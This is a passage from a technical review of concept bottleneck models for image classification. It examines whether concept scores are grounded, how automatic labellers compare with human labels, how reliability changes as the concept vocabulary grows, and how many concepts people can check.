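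The table gives results for those 17 attributes. The last column is each model's accuracy over all 112 concepts on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Detects the new attribute | Stops detecting the old one | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent, per-image labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
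| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | – |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detects the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. But the second column alone is a poor measure because it depends on how readily a model answers "yes". A version they tested with a separate network for each concept detected the new attribute in 0.4% of pictures and stopped detecting the old one in 100%, so it was answering "no" almost every time.

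The average of the two columns is fairer. Random guessing and always answering "no" both score 50% on it. A model that looks up the concepts by species scores 0%, because it misses every new attribute and keeps every old one. The independent bottleneck scores about 46%, the joint one 44%, the one with per-image labels 53%, the concept embedding model 66% and people 95%. The standard bottlenecks show no sign of following the visible attribute, but the concept embedding model sometimes follows it.

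Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species. Their blue jay example supports this, since the bottleneck gave the yellow-crowned bird exactly the concepts listed for ordinary blue jays. But a score of 46% is well above the 0% that pure lookup would produce. Some of the failures may come from the generated pictures, which differ from the photographs the models learned from. Concept scores on generated birds without a substitution would show how many.

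Vision-language models did somewhat better, though their scores are on a different scale. They chose among all the options for a body part, such as every crown colour, or "none", and guessing would be right 9.3% of the time. The best of six models, EVA-CLIP, chose the new attribute in 46.8% of pictures, compared with 92.4% for people, and the old attribute, which was no longer there, in 22.4%. Bottlenecks that take their concept labels or scores from such a model can inherit this tendency to choose a bird's usual attribute when the picture shows a different one.

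### Artificial objects with known concepts

In *Elements*, a set of computer-made pictures, every object has a shape, a colour and a texture, such as "red striped square", so nobody has to doubt the concept labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues used it to test concept layers on top of a frozen backbone. They call a concept layer faithful if its settings minimise the average concept error on the task, which they write as

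E[L(π(f(x)), c)]

Here f(x) is the activation of image x, π is the concept layer, c is the true list of concepts, L measures the error, and E is the average over the images the model will be used on. By this definition, a layer can be faithful on one set of images but not on another.

Faithfulness in this sense is weaker than grounding, because a snow detector counts as a faithful detector of red breasts if every red-breasted bird in the task images sits on snow.

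The task was to assign the single object in each picture to one of 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured accuracy with two final classifiers. One learned from the concept scores in the usual way. The other, the oracle classifier, applied the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts, so it can succeed only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

| How the concept layer learned | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Oracle classifier |
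|---|---|---|---|
| true labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| true labels, several objects that all have the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| true labels, several objects of which at least one has it | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| true labels, distant images such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| true labels with 25% random errors, task images | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| labels from CLIP (label-free bottleneck) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
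| labels from DINOv3 (label-free bottleneck) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| labels from Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show which concept layers are good. It can adapt to whatever the scores measure. If the "red" score rises for blue objects, the classifier learns to treat a high "red" score as a sign of blue. The oracle classifier always treats a high "red" score as a sign of red, and its accuracy drops to 0.21 for concepts learned on distant images and to 0.04 for VLG-CBM, when guessing would give 0.03.

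### Why 85% of concepts can be right and the class wrong

VLG-CBM's concept accuracy of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks next to that 0.04, because absent concepts are easy to get right. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most of the concepts on the list are absent from any given picture. If a vocabulary had 20 concepts and each picture contained three of them, a layer that marked everything absent would be right on 17 of 20, or 85%, without identifying any of the object's properties. With a shorter vocabulary, the layer would have to find some of the concepts that are present to reach 85%. It could still get the class wrong, because the oracle's rule needs the shape, the colour and the texture together.

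Accuracy can also make a layer look worse than it is. The layer in the second row got only 70% of the concepts right, yet the oracle classifier reached 0.99 using its scores. The scores were probably all too high or all too low. If a red square scores 0.9 for "red", 0.7 for "blue" and 0.6 for "green", a threshold of 0.5 marks all three as present and gets two wrong, but red still scores highest.

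The first problem affects any rare concept. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show a crest, a layer that marks every photograph "no crest" is 99% accurate but finds no crests. Its AUC, which depends on how the scores rank the images, is only 0.5. But a layer with a high AUC can still give unreliable answers. Suppose a threshold catches 90 of the 100 crests and wrongly flags 10% of the other photographs, which is 990. Only one in twelve flagged photographs then shows a crest. Anyone who relies on the name of a rare concept needs to know this fraction, the precision, as well as the AUC.

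Grounding DINO, the detector that labels VLG-CBM's training images, learned from natural photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the unfamiliar pictures, which show geometric shapes on white backgrounds. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but struggled to detect other concepts. VLG-CBM's 0.04 is therefore not an estimate of how it performs on photographs, such as those of birds. However, the learned classifier still scored 1.00, which gave no warning that the concept layer had failed. A developer who uses a detector on medical scans, where concept labels are scarce, could miss a similar failure.

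### Concepts learned from other images

For concepts that come from a separate dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a result from the theory of domain adaptation:

task error ≤ auxiliary error + d/2 + sampling term + λ

The two errors are the concept layer's average errors on the task images and on the auxiliary images it learned from. The sampling term shrinks as the datasets grow. d measures how different the two sets of activations are, and estimating it requires no concept labels. A second classifier, the discriminator, predicts from an activation which dataset the image came from. If it is wrong on a share ε of the images, d is about 2(1 − 2ε). A discriminator that does no better than chance has ε = 0.5, so d = 0 and adds nothing to the bound.

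The last term, λ, is the combined error of the single layer that does best across both datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible as long as the concept means the same thing in both, which is a further assumption. Even if people apply "striped" to fabrics and birds in the same way, a linear layer may be unable to detect both kinds of stripes with one set of weights.

The bound is too loose to be a guarantee. A discriminator that is wrong on 10% of images gives d/2 = 0.8, and an average error of this kind cannot exceed 1. The bound is more useful for ranking possible auxiliary datasets, since the correlation between d and the measured loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on the *Elements* pictures.

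On CUB and Broden, the correlation between d and the error was above 0.85, but the design of the experiment contributed to this. The positive examples of each concept came from one dataset and the negative examples from the other. When the datasets differ, a probe can separate the examples by telling the datasets apart, and it will then fail on the task images. The easier the datasets are to tell apart, the larger both d and the error become. The correlation might be weaker if both kinds of example came from the auxiliary dataset.

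### Why random label errors do less harm than consistent ones

The other danger is wrong labels on the right images. In the table above, 25% random errors hardly mattered, whereas the labels from CLIP did serious damage. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with the slope of the true concept error at the point where training on the faulty labels ends. For each concept and each activation, this slope is proportional to

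average of (faulty label − true label) × activation

If all of these averages are zero, the faulty labels produced the same concept layer as the true ones would have. Suppose a unit responds to water, and its activations on four photographs are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The first photograph shows water without a boat, the second shows water with a boat, and the other two show dry land.

| Photograph | Activation | Error, "boat" wherever there is water | Error, one mistake in each direction |
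|---|---|---|---|
| water, no boat | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| water, boat | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| land | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| land | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of error × activation** | | **0.5** | **0** |

The labeller that marks a boat wherever there is water makes only one mistake, but training on its labels makes the "boat" score respond more to water. The second labeller's two mistakes cancel out.

Random flips don't quite meet this condition. If a quarter of all labels flip at random, the best-fitting score is 0.75 for pictures with a triangle and 0.25 for pictures without one, where the true labels would give 1 and 0. The scores are wrong as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups, which fits the 0.98 in the table.

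Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest choosing the labeller whose errors correlate least with the activations. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. With the oracle classifier, the scores were 0.04, 0.54 and 0.78, which reverses the ranking. The bottlenecks also differ in how they use the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labeller. Still, the correlation ranks the least usable concept layer first, so it shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing a labeller.

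### Labels from models compared with labels from people

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, gave several pipelines the same human-written vocabularies, so that only the source of the labels or scores and the training differed. They used Shapes3D with 42 concepts, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) with 39 and CUB with 112. First they compared the automatic labels with the human ones. Each cell gives precision and then recall:

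| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal model | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The labels are worst on Shapes3D, although its concepts are simple colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-generated scenes are too unlike the models' training images. Grounding DINO's failure on *Elements* is consistent with this explanation.

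The high figures for CUB are less reassuring than they look, because the prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 named the class before asking about the concept. A model that reads "cardinal" can answer "red breast" from general knowledge, and that answer will be marked correct under species-level labels. Srivastava and colleagues had measured a precision of only about 0.72 for Grounding DINO on CUB, so the result must depend heavily on which concepts the detector searches for and which labels are treated as true.

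Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks and compared their class predictions with their concept scores. Each cell gives the F1 score for the class, which combines precision and recall, and then the average AUC of the concepts:

| Bottleneck | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, human labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| Label-free | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
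| LaBo | 0.76, 0.31 | 0.97, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |

Many of the concept values are far below 0.5, the AUC of random scores. This would mean that images with a concept usually score lower for it than images without it, which is hard to believe for so many concepts, and the paper doesn't explain the low values. The order of the models is probably more reliable than the values. The standard bottleneck has the best concept scores on all three datasets, though the label-free one predicts classes as well or nearly as well. VLG-CBM comes close to the standard bottleneck's concept scores only on the birds, which supports the view that its detector needs familiar images.

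The standard bottleneck has an advantage here because it learned from the same kind of labels that the test uses as ground truth. Its score of 0.91 on CUB may partly come from recognizing the species and inferring the concepts from it, as the masking and substitution tests suggest for this design.

Debole and colleagues also measured how far each score is about one concept only. They trained a model to predict all the human labels from the scores and recorded how important each score was for each label. If P is the share of a score's importance that goes to each of the K labels, its disentanglement is

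1 + Σ P log_K P

The result is 1 if all the importance goes to one label and 0 if it is spread evenly. With four labels, a "bangs" score that is equally important for bangs and for blond hair gets 0.5. On CelebA, the average was 0.74 for the standard bottleneck, 0.29 for the label-free one and 0.21 for VLG-CBM. In the bottleneck that learned from LLaVA-Phi3's answers, "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among the most entangled concepts. Both are strong clues to gender, the class in this task.

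All of these labellers were small or several years old, and Debole and colleagues left out larger multimodal models because of their cost. So the results don't show how well a current multimodal model would label the same pictures.

### Tests that don't need concept labels

The AUC of a concept and the correlation between label errors and activations both require true labels for the task images, which a developer with an automatic pipeline usually lacks. Four of the other tests can do without them:

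| Test | What the developer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding parts | positions of the parts in a sample of images | a score that uses the right part but the wrong property, such as tail length for "red tail" |
| Substitution | edited or generated images, and people to check them | features that nobody thought to change |
| Oracle classifier | class labels and a known rule from concepts to classes | a model that recognises the class and fills in its concepts |
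| Dataset discriminator | unlabelled task images and the auxiliary dataset | which concepts are wrong, and any errors in the labels |

For birds, a field guide could supply the rule for the oracle classifier. But a bottleneck that looks up concepts by species would pass that test perfectly, so on CUB the test would miss the failure that the other evidence points to. A developer can use the discriminator to identify an unsuitable auxiliary dataset before training, but not to check any particular score.

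Hiding parts and substituting features both test the scores themselves, and each makes up for weaknesses in the other. If the "red tail" score falls after someone covers the tail with a black patch, the patch itself might be the cause, and repainting the tail brown instead would help to check that. Both tests take human work for every concept, because someone has to locate the part or check the edit. For SUB, people looked at 40 pictures per attribute.

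## What weakens as the vocabulary grows?

Many bottlenecks fit each concept separately on top of a frozen backbone. The "crest" score for a photograph is then the same whether the list has 100 concepts or 10,000, because the weights for "crest" depend only on the backbone and the "crest" labels. But a longer vocabulary can still make the output as a whole less trustworthy, because it adds false alarms, concepts that are harder to detect, and names that overlap. Leakage also tends to rise with K, as we saw with the random concepts. Some of these effects follow from arithmetic, but others have been measured at only one vocabulary size.

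### More chances for a false alarm

Suppose a photograph shows 10 of the K concepts on the list. A detector reports each concept that is present with a probability of 95% (its sensitivity) and each concept that is absent with a probability of 1% (its false-positive rate). The share of reported concepts that are right is then about

(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × (K − 10))

| K | Correct reports | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
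|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% to keep the share at 91% with 10,000 concepts.

This result is certain if both rates and the number of visible concepts stay constant, but they may not. A longer list usually contains more concepts that are present in the picture, including general ones such as "animal". If a tenth of the list were present at every size, the share would stay at 91%. The false-positive rate can also change. It falls if the new concepts are easy to rule out, like "submarine" for a photograph of a bird, and rises if they are close to something in the picture, like "orange breast" for a cardinal.

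Detectors have trouble with such near misses. The FG-OVD benchmark gives a detector the correct description of an object along with wrong ones that change some of its attributes. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review, reports that detectors do worse when fewer attributes are changed. In *HA-FGOVD* (2024), Grounding DINO, the detector behind VLG-CBM's labels, has a mean average precision of 62.5% with the easiest wrong descriptions and 17.0% with the hardest. Fine-tuning can help a lot. It raised the *SL-Ground* (2026) detector's average on this benchmark from 18.0% to 61.6%, although it had raised Grounding DINO's only from 33.5% to 34.0%.

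Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether models could tell correct phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee", from near misses in actions and relations, such as "dog resting beside a frisbee". OWLv2, the detector that labels their training images, accepted 99.6% of the correct phrases and 97.0% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 89.4% of the correct phrases and 19.5% of the wrong ones, though it had also helped to write them. These pairs are deliberately hard, so the error rates don't apply to a whole vocabulary, where most absent concepts have nothing to do with the picture.

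The same paper also checks false alarms more directly. As in VLG-CBM, the detector searches each image only for the concepts that a language model listed for the image's class. When the bottleneck gave high scores to concepts outside that list, people judged 72.9% of those concepts to be present. They also confirmed 90.7% of the detector's "present" labels. The audited model appears to be the one for ImageNet, with 4,751 concepts. At that size, the formula above predicts that only 17% of reports are right, so its assumptions are too pessimistic for this model's strongest scores. But the audit covers 151 images and one value of K, so it can't show a trend. It also doesn't measure how many visible concepts the model missed.

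### Rare concepts are harder to detect

Vocabularies usually grow from common concepts towards rare ones. CLIP-Dissect, for example, starts from the most common English words. The frequency of a word in a text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If concepts in images follow the same pattern and the tenth most common appears in 10% of images, the 10,000th appears in 0.01%, or about 128 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A test set of 10,000 images would contain one example.

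Benchmarks for attributes show how much this matters. *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (2021) introduced VAW, a dataset with 620 attributes. *OvarNet* (2023) gives results on a second benchmark, OVAD, for models that have to recognise attributes without training on that benchmark's labels. The table shows average precision on both:

| Benchmark | Model | Common | Medium | Rare |
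|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAW | SCoNE | 76.5% | 64.8% | 48.0% |
| VAW | ResNet baseline | 71.1% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| OVAD | OVAD baseline | 48.0% | 26.9% | 5.2% |
| OVAD | OpenCLIP | 41.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

All eight models tested on VAW scored 28 to 30 points lower on rare attributes than on common ones. SCoNE gives rare attributes extra weight in training and more often shows the model images that contain them. It scored 2 points higher on rare attributes than the same network without these changes, but 2.9 points higher on common ones, so the gap didn't shrink.

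Part of such a gap can come from rarity. As with the rare crests in the previous section, if a detector's error rates are fixed, a larger share of its reports are wrong when fewer objects have the attribute. Average precision falls for the same reason, even if the detector separates objects with the attribute from those without it equally well. VAW's average precision is calculated only on objects labelled as having or lacking the attribute, so rare attributes may be less rare in the test than in the world.

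Better models have reduced the problem. *ArtVLM* (2024) reports an average precision of 59.4% on VAW's rare attributes, up from 48.0% for SCoNE. It rose from 22.9% to 86.1% for "spiral" and from 4.1% to 40.9% for "kissing", but fell from 69.8% to 53.3% for "nylon". An attribute's frequency alone is therefore a poor guide to whether its score is reliable. More recent work such as *SL-Ground* reports results by difficulty and type of attribute, not by frequency, so it is unclear how large the gap between common and rare attributes is for the best models of 2026.

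Many concepts from language models are also combinations, such as "a long, flowing tail". The combination may be rare even when each word is common. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) found that, across 12 datasets, image classifiers did worse on images with rarer combinations of attributes.

These measurements support a limited version of the claim that grounding weakens as the vocabulary grows. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 common concepts with an average precision of 76.5%, and a developer adds 900 rare ones with an average precision of 48.0%. The average for the whole vocabulary falls to about 51%, although the first 100 concepts score as well as before. Collecting more images of the rare concepts may avoid part of the drop.

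### Several names for the same feature

Some methods explain an activation by rebuilding it as a weighted sum of concept directions, and report the weights as concept scores. If there are more directions than dimensions, the weights aren't unique. Take the cardinal photograph with the activation (5, 3), and suppose the directions are (1, 0) for "red breast", (0, 1) for "thick beak" and (1, 1) for "red crest". All of these weights rebuild it exactly:

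| Red breast | Thick beak | Red crest | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The weights can be 5 − t, 3 − t and t for any number t. With 15,000 concepts whose directions span a space of 512 dimensions, 14,488 such numbers can be chosen freely.

Methods of this kind usually penalize the total weight in order to select one solution. If the weights can't be negative, the solution with the smallest total is the last row, which gives the thick beak a weight of 0 even if it is in plain view. The penalty therefore makes the answer unique, but the answer may still be wrong.

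It helps if the directions are very different from one another. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity between any two directions in the list, ignoring the sign. A standard result on sparse decompositions is that if an activation is an exact sum of fewer than

(1 + 1/μ) / 2

concepts, no other sum of as few or fewer concepts gives the same activation. For five concepts, this requires μ < 0.11. With two near-synonyms at μ = 0.9, the limit is 1.06, so the guarantee covers only activations made of a single concept. Automatic filters often leave such pairs in. Shi and colleagues remove a concept only when its similarity to another exceeds 0.9, measured with a combination of two text encoders. The guarantee is cautious, and a decomposition can be unique without meeting it. Still, the condition shows that the size of the vocabulary isn't the only problem. Two random directions in 512 dimensions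 typically have a similarity of only about 0.04, so a space can hold thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles. Names that people use for pictures are much more alike than that.

A bottleneck that computes each score separately has this problem in its final weights, though not in its scores. Let a and b be the two activations, so the scores are a for "red breast", b for "thick beak" and a + b for "red crest". Suppose the cardinal logit is 2a + b, which is 13 for the photograph. The final layer can compute it as 2 × red breast + thick beak, or as red breast + red crest. Both versions make the same predictions on every photograph. But if a person sets the "red crest" score to 0, the logit stays at 13 in the first version and falls to 5 in the second.

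The answer is provably not unique, but how often this misleads anyone in practice is harder to measure. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from a method called GRACE. GRACE compares an image's vector with the text vector of every concept, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to rebuild the image's vector. Synonyms inflate the similarities because each one matches the image, so a small network first multiplies each similarity by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the image.

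Peirone and colleagues measured redundancy by sorting a vocabulary of 15,000 concepts into 120 clusters of related terms. One cluster contains "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". For a typical class, the 25 strongest concepts came from 16 clusters with the extra network and from 9 without it. A list of 25 concepts may therefore contain far fewer than 25 separate observations.

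When weights must add up to 1, each score also depends on the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose "red breast" has a weight of 0.6 and "crest" 0.4. If someone adds "red chest" and it matches the image just as well as "red breast", the weights become 0.375 for each synonym and 0.25 for "crest". The score for "red breast" has fallen by more than a third, although neither the photograph nor the backbone has changed.

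Concepts can also overlap because they occur together. In GRACE, the strongest concept for pictures of rickshaws was "tokyo", and "casio g" was strong for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. A longer list contains more such associations, so the problem plausibly grows with K, but Peirone and colleagues didn't test this.

Overlap between names also affects human labels. The VAW researchers note that annotators often confuse white with beige. If people can't reliably choose between two names, their labels can't clearly establish whether a model chose the right one.

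### The best of 20,000 names

A method that searches a word list for a unit's name can also find a match by luck, and a longer list gives it more chances to do so. Suppose no word describes what a unit responds to, and each word on the list happens to fit one image in five. A given word then has about a 0.008% chance of fitting at least eight of the ten images that activate the unit most. The chance that at least one word does so is 0.8% with a list of 100 words and 79% with a list of 20,000.

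This calculation assumes the words are independent. Near-synonyms fit the same images, so 20,000 real words give fewer independent chances. But assuming that a word fits one image in five isn't extreme for a specialised dataset. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o check 60 concept names from their bird model, the names matched randomly chosen photographs 31% of the time, compared with 67% for the photographs that activated each concept most.

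Luck matters less if the method uses more images. With n images, the correlation between a unit's activations and the scores of an irrelevant word varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The best correlation among K independent words is then, on average:

| Images | Best of 100 words | Best of 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.040 |

Making the vocabulary 200 times as long strengthens the best chance match by only 60%, while using 100 times as many images reduces its strength to a tenth. This agrees with the calculation by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, in which the margin of error barely grew between 1,000 and 20,000 names. Chance matches are most likely to mislead when the choice of name depends on a handful of top images, or on a concept that appears in only a few images.

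A longer list also contains better names, which probably helps explain why CLIP-Dissect did better with longer word lists. A researcher can tell better names from lucky ones by choosing the name on one set of images and testing it on another. In the first example, a lucky name would fit only about two of ten new images that activate the unit.

This problem affects models that learn features first and have them named afterwards, but not bottlenecks whose units are trained to match names chosen in advance.

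### What happens when researchers change K

The most detailed recent experiment on vocabulary size is by Shi and colleagues. Their model has one concept layer for images and another for text. To classify a picture, it multiplies the picture's concept scores by those of each class name and adds up the five largest products. They retrained it with shorter vocabularies, chosen either at random or by how strongly the class names activate each concept. They also tried deleting concepts from the full model without retraining. On ImageNet, the accuracies were:

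| Concepts | Strongest concepts, retrained | Random concepts, retrained | Strongest concepts, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.3% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 2,000 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| 3,000 | 80.9% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| 4,751 | 81.7% | – | 81.7% |

Accuracy rises by 11 points between 500 and 2,000 concepts and by little more than one point after that. The last column shows that the full model can lose more than half of its concepts without becoming less accurate.

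On CUB, accuracy was still rising at the full vocabulary of 370 concepts, where it reached 76.5%. Shi and colleagues also counted the images in which at least one concept on the shorter list was labelled as present:

| Concepts | Accuracy, strongest | Images covered, strongest | Accuracy, random | Images covered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.6% | 44.8% | 10.9% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 58.9% | 24.3% | 46.6% |
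| 200 | 60.2% | 82.9% | 65.5% | 85.4% |
| 300 | 70.7% | 88.6% | 72.4% | 94.2% |

At each vocabulary size, the better set of concepts also covers more images. A short list probably fails mainly because many of the birds match none of its concepts. A long list can also have gaps. With a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts and no training on CUB, the model identified 36.3% of the birds, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. Shi and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary lacks some of the features that distinguish similar species.

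These tables measure classification, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the tables don't establish whether each score represents the concept it is named after. Another of their experiments shows that models with similar accuracy can produce very different concept scores. They trained the ImageNet model once with all concepts outside the class's list marked absent, and once with those concepts left out of the loss. Accuracy differed by half a point, but in the second version, an average of 106 more of these concepts per image had a score above 0.5.

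*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) shows a similar curve on 100 ImageNet classes. With 250 concepts, the concept-based model gave the same answer as CLIP on 69% of images. This rose to 89% with 1,000 concepts and 93% with 4,751. In *Concepts from Representations*, average accuracy on three datasets barely changed beyond 300 concepts, and the number of concepts needed didn't depend on the number of classes. A large enough set of random directions would also produce a curve that rises and then flattens, so the curve's shape isn't evidence that the concept names fit.

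Peirone and colleagues come closer to a test of meaning. They used GRACE to estimate how similar two videos are, for example in location or main action, by comparing the videos' concept weights. They then calculated the rank correlation with similarity ratings by people. The last column shows how much of the total weight falls on the 50 strongest concepts:

| Vocabulary | Concepts | Correlation with people | Weight on the top 50 |
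|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily pruned | 79 | 0.42 | 100% |
| Lightly pruned | 343 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 0.52 | – |
| Grouped verbs and nouns | 700 | 0.51 | – |
| Full | 2,139 | 0.56 | 73% |

GRACE's correlation with people's judgments falls by a quarter from the full vocabulary to the smallest one, so the longer list is better on this measure. Its explanations are more spread out, though, and a person who reads the top 50 concepts misses more than a quarter of the weight. Peirone and colleagues describe GRACE as robust to the choice of vocabulary, which is fair for another task, in which the model picks the video that fits a sentence. When the five candidates came from different videos, accuracy stayed between 80.3% and 82.1% for the last three vocabularies in the table.

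The correlation doesn't measure whether the names are right, either. Swapping the names "kitchen" and "football" in every video wouldn't change the distance between any two sets of weights or the correlation with people. A test on ADE20k images does measure where concepts respond, and GRACE scored 0.48, compared with 0.40 for an earlier method. But the researchers ran it with only one vocabulary. For each kind of object, they also first selected the concept that fitted best on training images, which might not be the one with the matching name.

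GRACE's two image vocabularies, with 15,000 and 18,490 concepts, are too close in size to show an effect of vocabulary size. Accuracy was similar on ImageNet (47.4% and 48.0%) but differed on flowers (25.1% and 32.1%). Since the two lists also come from different captions, the source of the concepts may matter more than their number.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found that vocabulary size affects how stable predictions are when the input is perturbed, but not in a consistent direction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) counts a vocabulary as large enough if erasing all its concepts changes the model's prediction on a sufficient share of images, and uses an intermediate list of 1,500 concepts. However, erasing enough random directions would also change the predictions. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) warns that a very large number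 of concepts may add noise and redundancy, but does not measure this.

The clearest evidence that concept errors accumulate comes from *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), which compares several final classifiers on random subsets of the concepts for CUB and CIFAR-10. Classifiers that used strict logical rules became less accurate as the number of concepts grew, while more flexible ones became more accurate. According to the paper, this is because a rule such as "red breast and crest and thick beak" fails if any one of its concepts is wrong. If each concept is correct 97% of the time and errors are independent, all 10 concepts in a set are correct on 74% of images, but all 100 in a larger set are correct on only 5%. A flexible classifier can compensate for a few errors, so its accuracy doesn't reveal them.

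None of these experiments shows how often each concept score is right at several values of K with the same images and backbone. Such studies are rare, if any exist. *AnyBottle* (2026) measures accuracy for different numbers of concepts, but cautions that accuracy alone doesn't indicate whether the individual concepts are coherent.

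## How many concepts can a person check?

A radiologist who wants to know why a model graded a knee as severe has to read the concepts behind that grade. Before the hospital uses the model, someone should also audit it to check whether each concept score in the vocabulary is reliable. The effort of reading an explanation depends on how many concepts contribute to one decision, while the effort of an audit depends on K, the vocabulary size.

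### Reading the explanation of one decision

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how people handle longer explanations. They recruited 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and showed each one ten photographs. Three groups saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present in each photograph, while the screen updated the scores of four possible classes. They then guessed which class the model had chosen. A fourth group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

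| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Visible concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts a person marked gave the model's class the highest score. Guessing would give 25%.

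People missed more concepts when the list was longer. They also spent less time on each concept (1.4 seconds with 32 concepts versus 2.2 seconds with 8), so haste may explain part of the increase. Their predictions hardly changed, and concepts had no clear advantage over example images. If the groups were equally large and the reported spread is between participants, the 4.8-point gap between 8 concepts and example images has a standard error of about 7 points.

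Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, based mainly on participants' preferences. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's answer, then picked the length they liked best. Of these participants, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Nobody had to mark a list of 64 concepts, so the experiment can't show that performance drops beyond 32. The limit is better understood as the longest list that many participants would accept, and nearly three quarters of them preferred 16 or fewer. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers who are debugging a model may accept longer lists.

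Many current models stay within this limit. VLG-CBM can work with about five concepts per class, and the label-free bottleneck uses 25 to 35. But to understand why the model preferred one species to another, a reader has to look at the concepts for both. A standard CUB bottleneck uses all 112 concepts.

A short list can still be mostly wrong. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, trained models to select a few of CUB's 312 attributes for each photograph and checked the selection against the per-image human labels. Four of their models illustrate the range:

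| Source of concept scores | Species accuracy | Attributes selected per photograph | Share confirmed by human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on human labels | 77.5% | 11 | 54% |
| trained on human labels | 80.0% | 49 | 34% |
| CLIP | 68.8% | 8 | 18% |
| CLIP | 83.2% | 51 | 15% |

The most accurate model has the lowest share of confirmed attributes. In the two photographs that Panousis and Marcos show, workers had marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes as present, so picking attributes at random would be right about 10% of the time. CLIP's selections are only slightly better, though the workers may have missed some visible attributes that CLIP selected.

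Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge from the selected concepts whether a model had classified an image correctly. Each person judged 30 images. Across models, average trust correlated strongly with the share of correct concepts (0.94) but negatively with the models' accuracy. People therefore noticed when concepts didn't fit, but this didn't help them identify the more accurate models.

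### Auditing the whole vocabulary

If a concept score gives the wrong yes-or-no answer on a share p of images, the chance that it makes no errors on n randomly chosen images is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 29, this chance is 4.7%. A person who checks 29 randomly chosen images and finds no errors can therefore rule out an error rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence.

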